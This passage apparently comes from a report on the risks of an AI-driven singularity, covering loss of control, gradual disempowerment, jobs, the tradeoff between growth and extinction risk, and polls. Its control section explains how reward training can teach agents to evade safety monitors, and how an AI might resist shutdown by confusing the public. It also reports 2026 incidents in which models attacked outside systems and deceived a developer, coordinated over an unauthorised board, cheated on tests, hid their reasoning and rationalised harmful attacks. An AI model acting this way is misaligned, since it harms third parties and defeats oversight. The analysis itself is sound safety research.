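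War could cut off the supply of advanced chips, since factories in Taiwan make most of them. The world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, which means about 70% of it is less than a year old, and losing the supply of new chips would end that growth abruptly. But the existing chips would keep working for years unless someone destroyed them, and a software intelligence explosion would not require new ones. Governments at war might also use more of those chips for military AI and drop the rules that had slowed research.

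An accident could make a pause politically possible. Amodei cited the escape of OpenAI's models in July as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, even though it hurt nobody and did little damage. A worse accident might lead a government to shut down training runs within days. If only one country did so, its rivals could continue. An emergency ban would also have the same gaps as a planned one, and governments would have less time to close them.

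## Loss of human control over the systems

The worst accident would be one that nobody could correct afterwards. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend, within the limits they set), gave three lectures in Toronto on the danger of an AI takeover. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the US military. Christiano thinks many people could well die in a takeover, and that humanity would lose its self-determination even if nobody did. He puts the chance of a takeover within three years at about even if development continues as fast as possible.

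### From rewards to a takeover

Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and the behaviour they reward can differ from what they wanted. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that gain reward for completing a mission and lose some when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts if it obeys the rules and in 80% if it breaks them. Success earns one point, and the monitor catches 10% of violations and deducts five points for each one it catches. Obeying the rules earns 0.2 points on average and breaking them earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so training reinforces breaking them, and the agent learns to treat rules as obstacles when it should treat them as evidence of what people want.

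A better monitor helps for a while. If it caught 20% of violations, breaking the rules would lose 0.2 points on average, and training would favour obedience. But Baum points out that more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. In this example, training would favour violations again once the agent got the detection rate back below 12%. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough either, because the agent can learn to respect rules only in situations that resemble that training.

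The next step of the argument is that power helps with almost any goal. Money, compute and freedom to act make most projects easier, and a system can't finish its project if someone shuts it down. A capable planner might therefore gather resources and resist interruption without any hostility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that power can be useful as a means but denies that every capable AI must seek it. The argument applies only to systems that plan far ahead and have goals that a modest amount of resources can't satisfy. A translation program that finishes in two seconds, for example, gains nothing from acquiring more computing power. AI companies are deliberately building systems that plan far ahead, but it is much less clear whether those systems will also have such open-ended goals.

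Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the starkest case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, a separate introduction to the subject that they co-wrote (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. If researchers build one with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Even an AI that wasn't hostile could kill people by using the land, energy and materials they depend on for something else. Bensinger and colleagues also expect AI to pass quickly through the human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AI research went the same way, people would have little time to study systems of roughly human ability before they faced far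 stronger ones.

Christiano's case depends more on institutions. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that developers would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that their risk assessment is probably too immature for them to notice in time. A company that did notice and held its model back might have it stolen. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI could resist a shutdown without defeating everyone, by keeping people from acting together. It could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the government was stopping a dangerous AI or abusing one itself.

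A takeover needn't end in extinction, which requires further steps. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the harmful behaviour, its effects, their spread, people's failure to intervene, the resulting catastrophe and the failure to recover. People live in many places and can adapt, so evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. Six independent steps, each with an even chance, would give extinction a probability below 2%, but this figure is too low because the steps aren't independent. A system capable enough to defeat the people trying to stop it would probably also be good at preventing a recovery.

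### What speed adds

Failures can go unnoticed for months. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a security test in January. If progress were ten times as fast as usual, a seven-month delay like this would span almost six years' worth of progress at the usual rate.

Speed would matter less if safety research accelerated as much as everything else, but people may want to do more of that work themselves because they have to judge whether they can trust the results. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the safety research and a fiftieth of the capability research. Even if AI did the rest instantly, safety research would run only ten times faster, while capability research would run fifty times faster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap" between what AI can do and what people can control. The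 gap has no agreed unit, and they note that people can still have enough control as it widens.

Larger jumps between models also make earlier tests less informative. If software efficiency improved at ten times the usual speed, models three months apart would differ 32-fold in efficiency, and a monitor that was reliable for the first might fail on the second. Christiano described a jump from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" AI in a few months. Developers could take smaller steps and test each one, but this would slow them down relative to rivals that didn't.

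Flaws can also pass from one generation to the next when AI helps to build its successors. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious, unnoticed flaw that all later generations inherit. After 20 generations, the chance that the latest model has such a flaw is 33%. The figure is the same whether those generations take two years or forty, but over forty years people would have far more time to find the flaw and go back to an earlier model.

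The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models would undermine safety research. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and that its answers were much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. AISI couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

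### How models behaved in 2026

The best evidence comes from tests of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the July attack on Hugging Face over several days, using a message board that nobody had authorised. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in a separate test environment. The agents spent much of their effort cheating on the test. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

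AISI had its own incident the same month. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the limits of the tests, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and in the worst case it deceived and tried to attack a real software developer unconnected to the test. The developer rejected its code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

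In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often a model tried to attack an outsider. Each challenge began with notes about earlier failed attempts, which gave the models a reason to look for another way in.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
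|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

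GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it mostly held back when an attack seemed too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but the newer ones also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

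Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated the July incident, starting just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes to make clear that the target was a real outsider. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Its clearly invalid arguments about the target all favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Baum expects training to favour this kind of motivated reasoning, though Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence about the cause indirect.

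Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, all in misconfigured security tests. These figures don't give a failure rate, because most of the other runs gave Claude no such opportunity. Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After investigating more closely, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe, and one type of monitor would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning was persuasive.

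In Anthropic's simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The tests differed in design, and Anthropic's could not be solved within the permitted limits, so no single percentage describes how safe a model is.

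Milder misconduct is common too. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI tests with 475 runs per model, in which GPT-5.4 took forbidden shortcuts 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. Most models didn't admit it afterwards. Anthropic (2026) recounts a case outside testing in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

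Together, these results are strong evidence that training produces behaviour developers don't intend. They provide less evidence about power-seeking. In one incident, Mythos 5 tried to get money and accounts it needed for its task, a small example of seeking resources as a means to an end. But in its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight.

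### What could keep people in control

Anthropic considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to hack anything and its safeguards are on. If that is right, the incidents may reveal faults that developers can fix, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Test results alone can't show how models behave in ordinary use if the models recognise tests. Independent auditors would have to check random samples of real work, especially long tasks in which breaking a rule would help. If serious violations stayed very rare in those samples as models became more capable, there would be much less reason to expect a takeover.

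AI might also do much of the safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith hopes for this in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he plans to make AI follow instructions first when it couldn't successfully go rogue, and then when it could. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that AI can have alien motivations and still follow instructions safely where it matters. Mythos 5 gave the right answer to a direct question and then did the opposite while working, which shows how hard the second stage could be.

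Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the remaining hope is that AI finds a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to rely on AI's safety research before they knew whether they could trust the AI. Researchers could test this by hiding known flaws in models and having AIs look for them, with some of the AIs secretly instructed to sabotage the search. If people could still get reliable answers, and the success rate kept up with the models' abilities, Carlsmith's plan would look much more promising.

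Other critics doubt that models form lasting goals. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found no evidence of strategic misalignment in any existing system. He sees models' habit of flattering their users as a sign of too much deference, which does not fit well with a drive for power. Since he wrote this in November 2025, agents have coordinated an unauthorised attack for days, which counts against part of his argument. The doubt about lasting goals remains, because those agents were still working on their test. Evidence of a lasting goal would be the same unintended aim appearing in many unrelated tasks, even when pursuing it made the model do worse at them. But a temporary goal could also be dangerous if the task were to spend several months building the model's successor.

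A slower singularity would leave more room to correct mistakes. A partial one might too, since an AI that is superhuman only at tasks with checkable answers could be poor at recruiting allies or confusing the public. But such an AI could still be superhuman at hacking, because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Christiano also thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control.

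The most useful measurement here would be how long a company takes to find and fix a serious flaw, compared with how long it takes to train the next model. If repairs are faster, people can correct each generation before it helps build another. Anthropic took seven months just to find its January incident, and in that time a company that trains a new model every three months would have finished two more.

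## Outcomes people would dislike even if the systems obey

Even if every AI system did what its owner asked, people who don't own one would have reason to worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone could use obedient AI to stage a coup, but people could also lose their influence without anyone planning it.

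### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a less visible reason matters more, namely that institutions can't function without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices and soldiers who will follow orders. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to educate people and not to provoke them too far.

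AI that did this work better and more cheaply would remove that reason. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Each AI system could follow its instructions perfectly while the economy and the state gradually became less responsive to what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil and need little tax from their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that rulers who can sell oil have less reason to pay for schools and roads or to allow freedoms. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If the comparison holds, citizens should secure a claim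 to the income from AI while governments still need them.

People could lose influence even as they got richer. If output grew tenfold while consumer spending fell from 70% to 14% of it, people would buy twice as much as before, but 86% of demand would come from elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

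*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a type of company for AI agents, suggests that governments could tax such companies' assets and give the proceeds to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Owning shares helps only if courts keep enforcing shareholders' rights. Someone with a job can recover from losing their savings, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment may not recover if that income stops.

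Tom Davidson is less worried. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario require either misaligned AI or a few people seizing power. If AI is aligned, he says, people can have it invest for them and advise them. He also thinks that a gradual process leaves time to respond, and that refusing to hand over decisions to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake" because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

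A singularity would weaken the point about time, because a loss of influence that would have taken thirty years might take three, less than one presidential term. Slow sectors of the economy would delay the loss, but perhaps not by enough. Personal AI advisers would protect people less if each citizen had one and the government had tens of thousands.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that these scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a weakness, because mass unemployment could bring down governments, or lead them to ban some uses of AI, long before voters lost the ability to demand such changes.

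Officials still collect taxes in the British king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people could likewise keep formal authority after losing their real influence. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is a better example of an open struggle than of a decline that nobody notices. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence.

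### What the evidence on jobs shows

If people are losing their economic importance, employment should be one of the first things to fall. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records and found that, from late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. They controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, so the fall wasn't just a result of some firms doing badly. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates had since risen, which may have hurt young programmers more than their colleagues.

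Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours. Both studies could be right, since firms may stop hiring beginners before they cut anyone's pay.

Neither study covers 2026, so they are a poor guide to the effects of today's AI agents. A fall in total employment wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because it could have many causes. Better evidence would come from similar firms that adopted the same AI at different times. If hiring began to fall at each firm soon after it adopted the AI, AI would be the likely cause.

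A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. People who lose their jobs lose bargaining power as well as income. Workers can threaten to strike or leave when an employer needs them, and benefit payments don't replace that power.

### Life when nobody's effort is needed

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom sets these problems aside and asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do anything people need and politics has gone well. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since many rich or retired people live happily without it. The harder problem is that effort would lose its point outside work too. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them just as fit, or to choose their own furniture if an AI knew better what they would like. A machine might even be better than parents at looking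 after their children.

Bostrom answers that a good life can still include pleasure, rich experience, activities that people enjoy for their own sake, and purposes that they create. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they make it their aim to get it there with a club. Other people can also give us purposes that no machine can take over. If a friend wants you at her wedding, a machine can't go in your place.

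Chess supports this answer, because people still play it even though machines have been far better for decades. But most players also have children, patients or customers who need them, so their enjoyment of chess is weak evidence that people would be content if every challenge in their lives were optional.

Optimists don't always address this worry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' reasoning about AI, sorted 19 arguments on whether freedom from work would be a gain or a loss of identity and purpose. Thirteen were optimistic, but at least twelve of these concerned productivity, access to skilled work or mistaken fears of unemployment, none of which settles how people would find purpose without work.

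In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the best-known hopeful account of advanced AI, Dario Amodei suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he hopes that billions of people will escape poverty. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, not from economic work, and that people can value an activity even when an AI would do it better. He is less confident about politics, where he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. The hopeful case therefore depends on people keeping enough influence to claim a share of the benefits.

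### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones asked how great a chance of extinction people should accept in return for such a future. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption by g = 10% a year, but that each year of using it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. If δ is 1%, people should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the limit is 5, so they shouldn't start.

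How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the wellbeing gained from extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises with the logarithm of consumption. Raising v by 4 therefore requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 33%.

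With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. Wellbeing is now 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Then v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%. People should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%.

Jones then assumes that all the risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting if consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

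| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, a gain of a seventh of the maximum. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which leaves a fourteenth, the 7.1% given for infinite consumption. An economic singularity is therefore worth little more risk than 10% growth if γ is 2 or more.

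Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years would justify a risk of more than 25%, even with γ = 3. So someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to have descendants. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. The extra weight increases both the loss from extinction and the benefit of longer lives, since both affect future generations. A rule that accepts a 91% chance of extinction is hard to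 take seriously as a guide to policy.

Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. In a 2025 correction to the paper, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

Everyone in the model gets the same percentage gain, but people start from different levels of consumption. If γ is 2 and the risk is 2% a year, the average American should refuse, but someone who consumes half as much has a v of only 2.5 and should accept the risk for about five years. If the owners of AI kept all the gains, everyone else should refuse any risk above zero, because they would gain nothing by taking it.

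### What Americans say they want

Polls on superintelligence use different questions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covered adults' views on "Superhuman AI", defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. A newer survey by the same firm, described in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), covered voters' views on AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Common Dreams reports a Data for Progress poll on a bill in Congress. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports AP-NORC results on AI in general.

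| Source | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | How to develop Superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable (30% never) |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
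| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Most of the 64% in the first row would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe. The question about the bill combined a pause with a ban, so people who wanted only one of them may have said yes. These figures therefore don't show that two thirds of Americans want a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 30% favoured stopping work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% favoured slowing down.

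The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that only 5% of people surveyed wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. Before answering, people read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that it could bring enormous benefits and extreme risks. Few had probably thought about this before, so their answers may depend on the description, but the result is so lopsided that different wording would be unlikely to reverse it.

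About 66% of respondents thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI. Nearly as many, 65%, thought the same about AI replacing human decision-making, and 65% also thought so about concentration of power. 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop such AI, but 22% thought it was a bad one. Those 22% might reject the benefit that most justifies taking risks in Jones's model.

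Opinion of AI has recently become more negative as the technology has improved. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative effect. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes had improved for two years before becoming less favorable this year, especially among young adults.

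### Dislike in advance and regret afterwards

These polls all measure how people feel before the event, and they may feel differently afterwards. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% said they would want a person as well as an AI to read their medical scans, even if the AI alone were proven more accurate. Some would probably change their minds after years of correct diagnoses. Others may value human involvement for itself, so greater accuracy wouldn't persuade them.

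People can also regret a technology they use every day. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered American students money to leave TikTok. Students wanted $59 on average to leave by themselves, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. They used it largely because others did. AI could spread in the same way if refusing it meant losing a job or falling behind at school, so widespread use wouldn't show that people were glad to have it.

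People's later approval of the outcome isn't decisive either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and were their closest companions, the systems would have helped form people's opinion that everything had turned out well. People asked today know much less about the result, but their views are more independent of it. Neither group is an ideal judge, which is a good reason to prefer changes that people can reverse if they regret them.

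The polls also cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Jones's model implies that people in poorer countries might accept risks that Americans reject, if they received a fair share of the gains. Most people in poorer countries cannot vote in the countries where the leading AI companies are based.
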